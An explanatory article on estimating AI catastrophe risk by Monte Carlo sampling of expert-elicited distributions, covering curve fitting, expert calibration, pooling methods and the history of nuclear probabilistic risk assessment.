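# Passing Expert Uncertainty Through AI Risk Models by Repeated Sampling

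## What does it mean to pass expert uncertainty through a risk model?

Passing expert uncertainty through a risk model is a way to estimate how likely a harm is when nobody has measured the quantities it depends on. Experts give a range for each quantity rather than a single figure. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the risk they imply, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a spread of risk estimates whose width reflects the experts' uncertainty. Nuclear engineers developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s, and since 2022 researchers have applied it to catastrophes that AI might cause or help to cause.

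### Why the numbers come from experts

A risk model is a set of steps and quantities that together give the probability or size of a harm. For example, a model of burglary might multiply the number of attempts on a street each year by the chance that a lock fails. The numbers a model needs, such as these two, are called its parameters, or inputs.

An insurer can look both up in its burglary records. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* why nobody can do the same for advanced AI. There is very little historical data, and tests in conditions close to real use are intractable. Developers also train these systems instead of designing them part by part, so they have no blueprint they could use to work out how a system will fail.

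Laboratories can measure capability, meaning how many tasks of a given kind a system solves. Touzet and colleagues insist that such a score is an input to a risk model, not its output, since it leaves open who would misuse the system, against whom, and what would stop them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) judged incident reports too scarce for robust statistics and a doubtful guide to newer systems in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion work from the same organisation, SaferAI. They allow a partial exception for biological attacks, because the lack of them in recent years puts a ceiling on how frequent they can be, though it does not provide an estimate.

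So modellers ask experts, whose opinions the risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes as both essential and controversial. Some experts are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and some may shade their answers towards the decision they want. She would ask experts only about the parts of a problem where they have real experience, which is one reason to split a catastrophe into steps and ask about each. That advice is hard to follow for AI, because few people may know both AI and, say, biological weapons.

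One reason to use numbers is that they can be compared with a limit. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator, which requires that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 aircraft-years. Errors are also much easier to notice in a numerical prediction than in a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses do not change, someone has to recheck the inputs.

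### A model with three inputs

A deliberately small model is enough to show the mechanics. Call it the example model:

yearly catastrophe rate = attempts per year × chance of passing a first barrier × chance of passing a second barrier

Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year, one attempt in ten passes the first barrier, and one in a hundred of those passes the second. Then the rate is 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 catastrophes a year, or one a century on average. These numbers are made up for illustration.

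The calculation would give "one a century" whether the 10 came from careful records or from a guess. For example, Murray and colleagues estimated the chance that ransomware criminals get their code running on a smaller company's machines. Their best guess was 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%, and they warned that the source material was weak. Without the range and the warning, that 50% looks as certain as the 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads, which is known almost exactly.

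The remedy is to replace each single value with a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the values a quantity might take. For a fair die, the distribution assigns one sixth to each face. A percentile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. If the 5th percentile for attempts is 1 a year, there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 1. The median is the 50th percentile, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. A 90% range runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

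| Input of the example model | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of passing the first barrier | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of passing the second barrier | 0.0033 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

All three distributions are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. A lognormal suits a quantity that people know only to within a factor. Here the experts think it as likely that attempts exceed 100 as that they fall below 1, ten times the median in one direction and a tenth of it in the other. (Turning an expert's answer into a curve of this sort takes some care and some choices of its own.)

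The three inputs are also independent, so finding out that attempts are frequent would not change anyone's view of the barriers. This assumption is convenient but often false in practice. Murray and colleagues concede that more people might attack if success became more likely, and that their model leaves this link out.

### Running the model many times

Monte Carlo sampling means drawing input values at random many times and running the model on each set. To learn how often two dice total more than nine, one could roll them ten thousand times and count. One set of sampled inputs, together with the result it gives, is a draw. Three draws from the example model might look like this:

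| Attempts per year | First barrier | Second barrier | Resulting yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.0104 |
| 60 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.0288 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.007 | 0.0019 |

Sorting the results of ten thousand draws from smallest to largest gives the median, which is the middle result, and the 90% range, which runs from the 500th result to the 9,500th. For the example model, the median rate is 0.01 catastrophes a year, the 90% range is about 0.0007 to 0.14, and the mean is about 0.036. The best guess was one catastrophe a century, but the 90% range runs from about one every 1,400 years to one every seven years.

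When the inputs are independent, lognormal and multiplied together, a pocket calculator gives the same result. Let σ be the standard deviation of an input's logarithm, which equals ln(95th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.645. This is 1.40 for attempts, 0.42 for the first barrier and 0.67 for the second. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, and because the inputs are independent, the squares of their σ values also add. The squares are 1.96, 0.18 and 0.45, which sum to about 2.58, so σ for the product is the square root, 1.61. The 90% range runs from the median divided by e^(1.645 × 1.61), or about 14, to the median multiplied by the same factor. The mean is the median, 0.01, times e^(2.58 ÷ 2), or about 0.036. Most risk models have branches, alternative routes and inputs with other distributions, so this shortcut isn't available, but sampling still works.

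Multiplying the three low ends together, and then the three high ends, gives a range of 0.00017 to 0.6, which is far wider than the sampled range and too wide to be a 90% range. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three are at or above their 95th percentile at once is one in 8,000. Other combinations can also push the rate above 0.6, but together they account for only about half a per cent of draws.

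A risk model's headline figure depends on whether the analyst reports the mean (the ordinary average) or the median. If nine households on a street earn 30,000 a year and the tenth earns 3 million, the median income is 30,000 and the mean is 327,000. In the example model, a minority of draws combine many attempts with weak barriers, and they pull the mean up to 3.6 times the median. About 79% of draws fall below the mean. From identical inputs, one analyst could therefore report the median of one catastrophe a century and another the mean of nearly four, without either making a mistake.

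### Ignorance and chance

Paté-Cornell uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If the die is balanced, each face has a probability of one sixth, but the next throw is still unpredictable. This is aleatory uncertainty, the chance variation that would remain if every parameter were known. But the die may be loaded in some unknown way, which makes the probabilities themselves uncertain. This epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and throwing the die a few hundred times would reduce it.

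If we knew that the true rate in the example model was exactly 0.01 catastrophes a year, there would be no epistemic uncertainty left. There would still be a chance of about 9.5% of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years, assuming catastrophes strike independently of one another, and we couldn't find out whether one would happen by studying attackers or barriers. The range from 0.0007 to 0.14 is epistemic uncertainty, since better evidence about attempts would narrow it. Murray and colleagues sample only the epistemic uncertainty. Each draw fixes one value for every parameter, and the rest is arithmetic. Simulating chance outcomes as well takes a second loop inside the one that draws the parameters.

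In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), the American risk consultants Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick use a coin to show how frequency and probability are related. They imagine tossing it 10,000 times and asking what share will come up heads. They call that share a frequency, which one could measure in principle. Nobody knows it before the tosses, so they describe it with a curve over the possible shares, and they reserve the word probability for the degree of belief that the curve expresses. The chance of heads on the next toss is the mean of that curve, not its median. Likewise, the expected number of catastrophes next year in the example model is the mean rate, 0.036, even though most draws put the rate lower.

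### Resampling opinions and resampling data

Drawing repeatedly from experts' distributions, or from the pool of their answers, is also called resampling. Statisticians use the same word for a different method, the bootstrap. Suppose an engineer has recorded 200 repair times for a pump. She draws 200 values from that list at random, allowing repeats, averages them, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the averages shows how much her result might have changed if she had recorded 200 other repairs.

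The bootstrap starts from measurements of the quantity being estimated. Ten experts' guesses about the number of attempts are not measurements, even if the computer processes them in the same way. If all ten experts share a mistaken assumption, every draw will reflect it. More draws give a smoother estimate of what the experts believe, but they don't make those beliefs more accurate.

Monte Carlo simulation carries the uncertainty caused by scarce data through to the final answer, which a single best guess would not do, but it adds no information. Touzet and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the method's drawbacks, yet they overstate its value when they present it as a way to compensate for scarce data.

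### From reactors to AI

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, usually called WASH-1400, as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. The study began with a meeting in March 1972. As Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident, and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Rasmussen proposed to use fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it, and to add up the probabilities by computer. His team had to estimate the probability of a kind of meltdown that had never happened, a problem AI modellers would recognise.

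They did have some records on pumps, valves and pipes, but the quality was very mixed. The study's data volume, the NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), describes two ways to handle them. In a point calculation, the analyst looks for one precise value per component, which requires detailed data on its make, its operating environment and the way it fails. In what the volume calls the random variable approach, the analyst gives each failure rate a range and a distribution. The argument for using ranges was that a risk assessment needs to be right only to about a factor of ten, so the team could use data with errors too large for a point calculation.

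The executive summary, which is the part that most people read, left out the uncertainty. According to the NRC's short retrospective, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the summary presented very low accident probabilities with more assurance than the limited data could support, and some officials had hoped to use the numbers to prove that reactors were safe. Critics attacked the calculations. Kaplan and Garrick note that an official review committee in 1978 complained mainly about the uncertainty of the study's risk curves.

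Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 paper partly answered this. They wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The result is a list of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its damage. They objected to defining risk as probability times consequence because that equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They argued that a single number was "not a big enough concept" and that describing risk takes a curve showing how likely each level of damage is, plus a family of curves showing how uncertain that curve is. The example model is a simple version of this, with one level of damage and a distribution over how frequently it occurs. When critics worried about accidents that nobody had thought of, Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts should add a category for them and estimate its frequency too, starting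 from the fact that none had happened yet.

The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, appeared in its final form in 1990 and combined expert judgment with Monte Carlo sampling. Panels of experts supplied distributions for important questions about how an accident would unfold, and the sampling passed the uncertainty through the whole analysis.

Work on AI risk came much later. Touzet and colleagues point to a 2017 fault tree by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, which mapped routes to a catastrophe from superintelligent AI but included no numbers. In 2022 essayists began to resample guesses about the risk of losing control of AI, and by December 2025 SaferAI had a full procedure, which it tried out on AI-assisted cyberattacks. In that work, Murray and colleagues rely heavily on historical rates and case studies for attacks without AI, and they need expert judgment mainly to estimate the difference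 that AI makes.

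## How does an expert's answer become a probability distribution?

Monte Carlo sampling needs a complete probability distribution for every input, but an expert can usually give only three or four numbers. The analyst has to supply the rest by deciding what the numbers mean, which family of distributions to use and how much probability lies outside the expert's range. These decisions can change an input's mean by more than half while the expert's answers stay the same.

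### Four questions

Murray and colleagues question their experts using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain the procedure in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (2017). Each expert first answers alone. The experts then see one another's answers, discuss them and answer again in private, without having to agree. An analyst combines the second set of answers.

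Take the chance that ransomware criminals with a capable AI system get their code running on a small company's machines. An expert answers four questions in this order (the answers are invented):

1. What is the lowest plausible value? 0.2.
2. What is the highest plausible value? 0.7.
3. What is your best guess? 0.5.
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range contains the true value? 60%.

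The interviewer asks for the range first, hoping that the expert won't pick a number and add a little on either side. Unusually, the fourth question asks the expert to state their confidence in that range. In a three-point procedure, the interviewer sets the confidence level and asks for, say, a range that the expert is 90% sure of. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues compared the two formats in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), and found signs that experts who state their own confidence are less overconfident.

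The discussion catches mistakes that later statistics could not repair. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people questions about the Great Barrier Reef. One question was how many crown-of-thorns starfish, on average, surveyors would count in a two-minute tow at a particular reef. One participant wrote 60, realised during the discussion that this was an error, and changed it to 0.6. The surveyors counted an average of 0.14.

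### Stretching a range from 60% to 90%

Experts who choose their own confidence levels give ranges that an analyst can't compare directly. Hemming and colleagues put them on a common footing by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by the target confidence divided by the stated confidence. To stretch the ransomware answer from 60% to 90%, the factor is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5:

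lower end = 0.5 − (0.5 − 0.2) × 1.5 = 0.05

upper end = 0.5 + (0.7 − 0.5) × 1.5 = 0.8

If the stretched range runs into impossible values, such as a negative number of starfish, they cut it off at the limit.

This rule assumes that a range widens in proportion to confidence. That is true if the probability is spread evenly on each side of the best guess, up to a fixed limit. At 100% confidence the range would run from 0 to 0.83, so a success rate of 0.85 would be impossible. A bell curve thins out gradually, and widening a 60% range to a 90% range means multiplying its width by about 1.95. Here that would give a range from −0.09 to 0.89, but a probability can't be negative. The linear rule is therefore a rough convention, and it produces narrower ranges than a bell curve would.

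Hemming and colleagues used it to draw charts for the discussion, because they had found that more elaborate curves made little difference there. They warn that the four questions were not designed to define a probability distribution on their own. The expert hasn't said whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the most likely value, or how the remaining 40% divides between values below 0.2 and values above 0.7. An analyst who skips the stretching and fits a curve directly to the 60% range will usually put 20% on each side, but the expert may have meant 5% and 35%.

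One solution is to ask experts for percentiles directly. For the *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, which concerns the plant bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa*, experts gave the 1st and 99th percentiles, then the median, then the quartiles that enclose the middle half of the probability. The working group fitted a curve to the agreed values, and the experts reviewed it. This method leaves much less to the analyst's judgment, but it requires more questions and experts who are comfortable with percentiles.

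### Fitting a curve to a probability

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the companion study of cyberattacks, treats an expert's best guess as the mode, the value at which the curve peaks. It cites research suggesting that people tend to report the mode of what they believe and find it easier to give than other averages. Careful wording also helps, and *Use of expert elicitation in the field of occupational hygiene* asked for the "most common" value to make sure the answer was a mode.

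For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The height of the curve at x is proportional to

x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1)

A beta distribution has a mean of α ÷ (α + β) and, when both parameters are above 1, a peak at (α − 1) ÷ (α + β − 2). Someone who started out thinking all success rates equally likely, then saw eight attacks succeed and five fail, would end up with a beta distribution with α = 9 and β = 6. Larger parameters give a narrower curve, as more observations would.

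A beta distribution sometimes fits an expert's numbers well. When SaferAI tested its review process, it deliberately showed a cybersecurity expert an inflated estimate for the ransomware step. The expert objected and suggested a low value of 40%, a best guess of 60% and a high value of 80%. A beta with α = 9 and β = 6.33 peaks at 60%, and its 90% range runs from about 38% to 78%, close to the expert's low and high values.

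No beta distribution fits SaferAI's original estimate for that step, which has a mode of 50% and a range from 20% to 90%. If the mode is 50%, then (α − 1) ÷ (α + β − 2) = ½, so α = β. A beta with equal parameters is symmetric around 50%, so its 5th and 95th percentiles are equally far from the middle, but SaferAI's are 30 points below and 40 points above. The invented answer from earlier has the same problem, with percentiles 45 points below and 30 points above.

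A fitting program will return a curve anyway, but the curve won't match every number in the estimate. If the program keeps the peak at 50% and fits the two ends as closely as possible, the range becomes 15% to 85%. If it matches 20% and 90% exactly, the peak moves to about 63%. An analyst should therefore check the fitted curve's peak and percentiles against the original answer and show the expert any mismatch.

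### Fitting a curve to a quantity

A number of attacks or a sum of money has no natural upper limit of 1. For these inputs Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, a beta rescaled to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with its peak at m and its mean fixed by

mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

With a minimum of 10 attempts a year, a mode of 50 and a maximum of 500, the mean is 710 ÷ 6, or about 118. This is more than twice the best guess of 50, because the curve extends much further above that guess than below it.

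However, that calculation treats 500 as the maximum possible value. Murray and colleagues have a computer adjust a and b until the curve's percentiles are close to the expert's, rather than setting a and b to the expert's low and high values. If 500 is a 95th percentile, the PERT has to extend to about 1,000.

The lognormal distribution from the example model is an alternative with no maximum at all. These are some of the curves that an analyst could draw from the same three numbers:

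| Meaning given to 50 and 500 | Curve | Mean | Chance of more than 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode and maximum | PERT from 10 to 500 | 118 | 0 |
| Mode and 95th percentile | PERT from 0 to 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Mode and 95th percentile | Lognormal | 170 | 0.8% |
| Median and 95th percentile | Lognormal | 133 | 1.6% |

The example model multiplies independent inputs, so its mean rate of catastrophes rises in proportion to the mean number of attempts. Replacing the first curve with the second would raise that rate by about 70%.

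Replacing the PERT that stops at 500 with a lognormal that has the same peak and leaves 5% of the probability above 500 raises the mean from 118 to 170. Much of the increase comes from no longer treating 500 as the maximum. If the PERT also leaves 5% above 500, its mean is higher than the lognormal's, because it puts more weight on values in the hundreds. The main difference between these two curves is that only the lognormal gives any probability to values above 1,000.

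None of the last three curves has its 5th percentile at the low value of 10. A lognormal that peaks at 50 can't, because its 5th percentile never falls below about 25, however wide the curve is. *Fitting of distributions to experts stated beliefs*, a technical appendix, describes the same problem with a mode and an 80% range. A curve could always match the mode and the upper bound, but sometimes no curve exactly matched the mode and the lower bound. The appendix therefore fits one curve to each pair, using the closest available when there is no exact match, and blends the two with equal weight.

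A maximum makes sense if the quantity has a real limit, such as the number of companies that could be attacked. It is harder to defend for the damage from a single attack, because the worst case may be far beyond anything on record. Murray and colleagues mention the lognormal as an option for costs but kept to the beta family for simplicity.

### Doubt about an average, or the spread of cases

Small companies' defences vary from almost none to good, so the chance of getting code to run differs from target to target. Murray and colleagues want the average chance over all attempts, with a range that expresses doubt about that average.

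An expert asked to estimate an average can easily give the range of individual values instead. For example, someone might say that the average height of men in a city is between 174 and 180 centimetres, but that individual men's heights range from 160 to 195. If the analyst wanted the first kind of range and the expert gives the second, the model's output will look far more uncertain than it should.

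Sometimes researchers need the spread of cases. In the occupational hygiene study, experts estimated the lowest, highest and most common concentrations of substances in workplaces, and the researchers compared the resulting distributions with measured ones. Those questions look much like the IDEA questions, so the wording has to make clear which kind of range the expert should give.

The difference between uncertainty about the average and variation among cases matters most when a few cases cause most of the harm. Suppose that 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and the hundredth costs $90 million. The average is about $1 million. An expert could know that average almost exactly and give a very narrow range, and the model would then not represent the $90 million attack at all. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their three-point estimates cover uncertainty about the mean, not the full range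 of cases. They say this probably understates total risk when extreme cases are common, and they recommend modelling those cases separately.

### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

The calculations so far assume that the expert's stated confidence is accurate, but such confidence is often too high. In a dissertation on overconfidence, Haran reports that 90% ranges typically contain the right answer about half the time.

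Studies of the four-question format have found better results, though they score 80% ranges. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies, two with epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 participants) and one with 34 ecologists and biologists. Across the three studies, 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (margin of error 3.5 to 20.3). They estimated the format's advantage over the three-point format at 0.61 standard deviations, but this is much less certain because the margin of error extends almost to zero.

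The reef study gave a similar figure. Thirteen of its 14 questions eventually had known answers, and the typical participant's 80% ranges contained them 69% of the time. After the discussion, the combined ranges of small groups contained them 77% of the time. Hemming and colleagues found no important link between accuracy and either years of experience or self-rated expertise, so choosing the most senior people would not have solved the problem.

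An analyst could widen the ranges to compensate for overconfidence, but this can greatly increase the mean. In the example model, the 90% range for attempts runs from 1 to 100 a year around a median of 10, and the lognormal's mean is about 27. Suppose the expert is as overconfident as those in the Speirs-Bridge studies. The range should then be about 1.3 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, running from 0.5 to 195, and the mean almost doubles to 51. If the expert's range has only a 50% chance of containing the true value, as in Haran's figure, the 90% range should run from 0.04 to about 2,750. The mean is then about 3,400 attempts a year, which is above the 95th percentile. This mean comes from extending the lognormal's upper tail to values on which no expert had given a view.

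Haran's remedy is to divide the full range of possible values into intervals and ask the expert for the probability of each. Haran found that this reduces overconfidence and sometimes removes it. The answers also form a rough distribution, so the analyst has to assume less about its shape.

These hit rates come from questions whose answers researchers could look up or wait for, such as infection rates and starfish counts. Most inputs to an AI risk model can't be checked this way. Murray and colleagues therefore ran a weaker check on their nine cybersecurity experts. They tested whether each expert gave wider ranges on questions where his or her best guess was further from the group's average. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if width and distance always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. The experts' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.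 Only some experts seem to have known when their best guesses were far from the group's average, and Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group could be far from the true value.

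## How are several experts' answers combined?

A panel of nine experts produces nine distributions for every input, but each draw needs a single value, so the analyst must decide how to pool the distributions. The analyst must also decide whether one draw may combine one expert's view of the first step with a different expert's view of the next. In a model with many steps, allowing this can change the mean risk more than a hundredfold.

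### Mixtures and averaged percentiles

The simplest pool is a mixture, in which the computer chooses an expert at random and then draws from that expert's distribution. If expert i has the curve fᵢ(x) and all n experts count equally, the mixture is

f(x) = [f₁(x) + … + fₙ(x)] ÷ n

*Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) credits the idea to the statistician Stone, whose "opinion pool" also allows unequal weights. A mixture is wider when the experts disagree, because its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means.

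The other common method is to average percentiles. The combined 5th percentile is the average of the experts' 5th percentiles, and so on for every percentile r:

Q(r) = [Q₁(r) + … + Qₙ(r)] ÷ n

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, show how averaging experts' percentiles can go wrong. If one expert gives a 90% range from 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, where neither expects the answer to be. The averaged range is only as wide as the average expert's range, however far apart the experts are. Averaging percentiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, because a distribution's mean is the average of all its percentiles. But it removes the disagreement between experts, and with it much of the chance of extreme values.

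Taylor and Meng point out that mixtures tend to spread too widely, and that averaged percentiles are sharper and may be better calibrated. Sharper results would help if each expert's own ranges were wide enough, but they usually aren't. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports a check of both methods on 33 studies that included questions with known answers. The averaged percentiles missed the truth often enough for a statistical test to reject them at the 5% level in 18 studies, compared with only one for the equal-weight mixture.

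Mixtures also give better single estimates. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their mixture was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from using the mixture's median.

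Some analysts average the logarithms of probabilities, or of odds. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.0000001%. The ordinary average is 0.5%, but averaging the logarithms gives about 0.0003%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, argues that the expert who says 1% may know the reasons for a tiny figure and still have good grounds for a higher one, so pooling should not largely discard that opinion. This is persuasive if both experts are competent, but if the one who says 1% is careless, the ordinary average depends almost entirely on a careless estimate.

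### Weights from test questions

The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues introduced in the late 1980s, weights experts by how well they answer test questions. There are often about ten questions, drawn from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that each expert gets a calibration score and an information score, which combine into a weight.

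Suppose experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Call these expected shares p, and the shares an expert achieved on N questions s. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the expected shares this badly, or worse, by luck:

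C = P(χ²₃ > 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p))

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to judge such mismatches. Suppose an expert gives ranges for ten quantities, and the numbers of true values in the four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1. This expert scores 0.83. Another expert, with counts of 2, 3, 2 and 3, scores 0.014. Half of the true values lie outside the second expert's 90% ranges, as in Haran's figure for typical overconfidence.

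The information score rises as ranges get narrower, and doubling it corresponds roughly to halving their width. Without it, an expert could earn a good weight with enormous ranges. The weight is then

w = C × information if C is at or above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

before the analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the overconfident expert is twice as informative, and the threshold excludes neither, the weights are about 3% and 97%. Narrow ranges can't compensate for poor calibration, because calibration scores differ by factors of hundreds or thousands and information scores only by small factors.

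The analyst can also choose the threshold that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions. In 12 of the 33 studies, a version of this optimisation gave one expert all the weight.

### Do the weights work?

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 early studies, and performance weights won in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes the comparison for judging each pool by calibration times information, which is also the formula for the weights. The comparison also used the same questions to set and test the weights.

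Colson and Cooke addressed the second problem with cross-validation. They set the weights on 80% of the test questions, scored the pools on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had beaten equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when the same questions were used to set the weights and score the pools. With cross-validation, performance weights won in 26, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 questions, and performance weights won in 42.

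In these comparisons, performance weights won on the combined score because their ranges were much narrower, even though they were less well calibrated. On questions that had played no part in setting the weights, the mean calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Narrower ranges are useful for choosing between two engineering designs, but less useful in a risk model, where a range that is slightly too narrow can leave out the worst cases.

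Earlier tests, which removed one question at a time, were less favourable. Robert Clemen found performance weights ahead in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that this kind of test is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert says that a coin has a 0.8 chance of landing heads and another says 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts get the same weight, and the pool gives each side a chance of 0.5. Removing one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight, so the pool gives the removed tail only a 0.32 chance. Likewise, it gives any removed head only a 0.32 chance.

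The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe have a more basic objection, which *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) summarises. They argue that ten test questions are too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replied that they had ignored the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence could settle the question.

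Ten questions can reveal large differences in experts' calibration, and such differences are common. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Cooke and colleagues also tested whether these gaps were due to luck by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

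Ten or even sixteen questions are not enough to rank good experts reliably. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with every possible set of three questions left out. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on the questions omitted. A simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) suggests weights without an optimised threshold as a compromise. With 8 experts and 20 test questions, these reduced the prediction error on new questions to between 0.81 and 0.87 of the equal-weight error. Optimising the threshold put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing.

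A panel of language models can easily answer any number of test questions, so the shortage matters less there. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested such panels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For a panel of different models, Cooke's weights gave 94.3% correct answers and equal weights gave 92.1%, while the best single model scored 93.5%. The methods were harder to distinguish when the panel's members were similar. This suggests that weighting may not help much with SaferAI's five simulated experts, which are one model playing five roles.

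For AI risk, finding suitable questions may be harder than finding enough of them. An expert who knows last year's ransomware payments may have no special insight into what criminals would do with an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

### Agreement through discussion

The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, combines experts' answers through negotiation instead of a weighting formula. As in the IDEA protocol, experts first judge alone and then discuss their reasons. They then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion, though no expert has to adopt it as a personal opinion.

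If one expert has misread the question, the group can disregard that answer, whereas a mixture of nine experts' answers would still give it one ninth of the probability. But a forceful speaker can pull the group towards a bad answer, although IDEA's private second round limits that pressure. The agreed curve also may not show how much the experts disagreed.

With SHELF, the group produces one curve per input, so the sampling cannot draw from individual experts, and any link between inputs has to come from somewhere else.

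### One expert per draw, or one per input

Suppose an attack has two steps. Expert A gives each step a 0.9 chance of success, and expert B gives each step 0.1. A whole-expert draw takes both numbers from the same person, so half the draws give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and half give 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The mean is 0.41.

If the computer instead picks an expert separately for each step, it also produces combinations that neither expert proposed:

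| Source of step 1 | Source of step 2 | Chance that both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.81 |
| A | B | 0.09 |
| B | A | 0.09 |
| B | B | 0.01 |

The mean is now 0.25, though only the sampling rule has changed. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how much the two numbers rise and fall together. Here the product of the means is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Whole-expert draws add a covariance of 0.16, while with separate draws the covariance is zero. With ten such steps, whole-expert draws give a mean of about 17%, and separate draws give about 0.1%.

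The combined probability is 0.41, higher than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though each expert treats the steps as independent, because we don't know which expert is right. Success at the first step is evidence for A, whose probability of being right rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of success at the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Separate draws leave out this evidence and give 0.25. Geometric pooling, which multiplies the experts' probabilities for each combined outcome, takes the root and rescales the results to add up to 1, also leaves it out and gives 0.25 in this example. Colson and Cooke mention that advocates of geometric pooling value it for preserving independence.

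Separate draws can sometimes produce the higher figure. Suppose C thinks only elite attackers pass the first step but they then find the second easy, and so answers 0.1 and 0.9. D thinks anyone can pass the first step but few can pass the second, and answers 0.9 and 0.1. Both experts put the overall chance at 0.09, and whole-expert draws also give 0.09. Separate draws give 0.25, nearly three times what either expert believes.

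Whole-expert draws are therefore the better choice when every expert has answered every question and each expert's answers need to be read together. This is especially true when experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, because each estimate then depends on that expert's view of who reaches that step.

Separate draws are defensible when the experts' disagreements on different inputs are unrelated, for instance because they come from different gaps in knowledge. They may also be unavoidable if the analyst follows Paté-Cornell's advice and asks people only about what they know. Criminologists might then estimate the number of attempts and network engineers the strength of the barriers, so no one would supply a complete set of answers.

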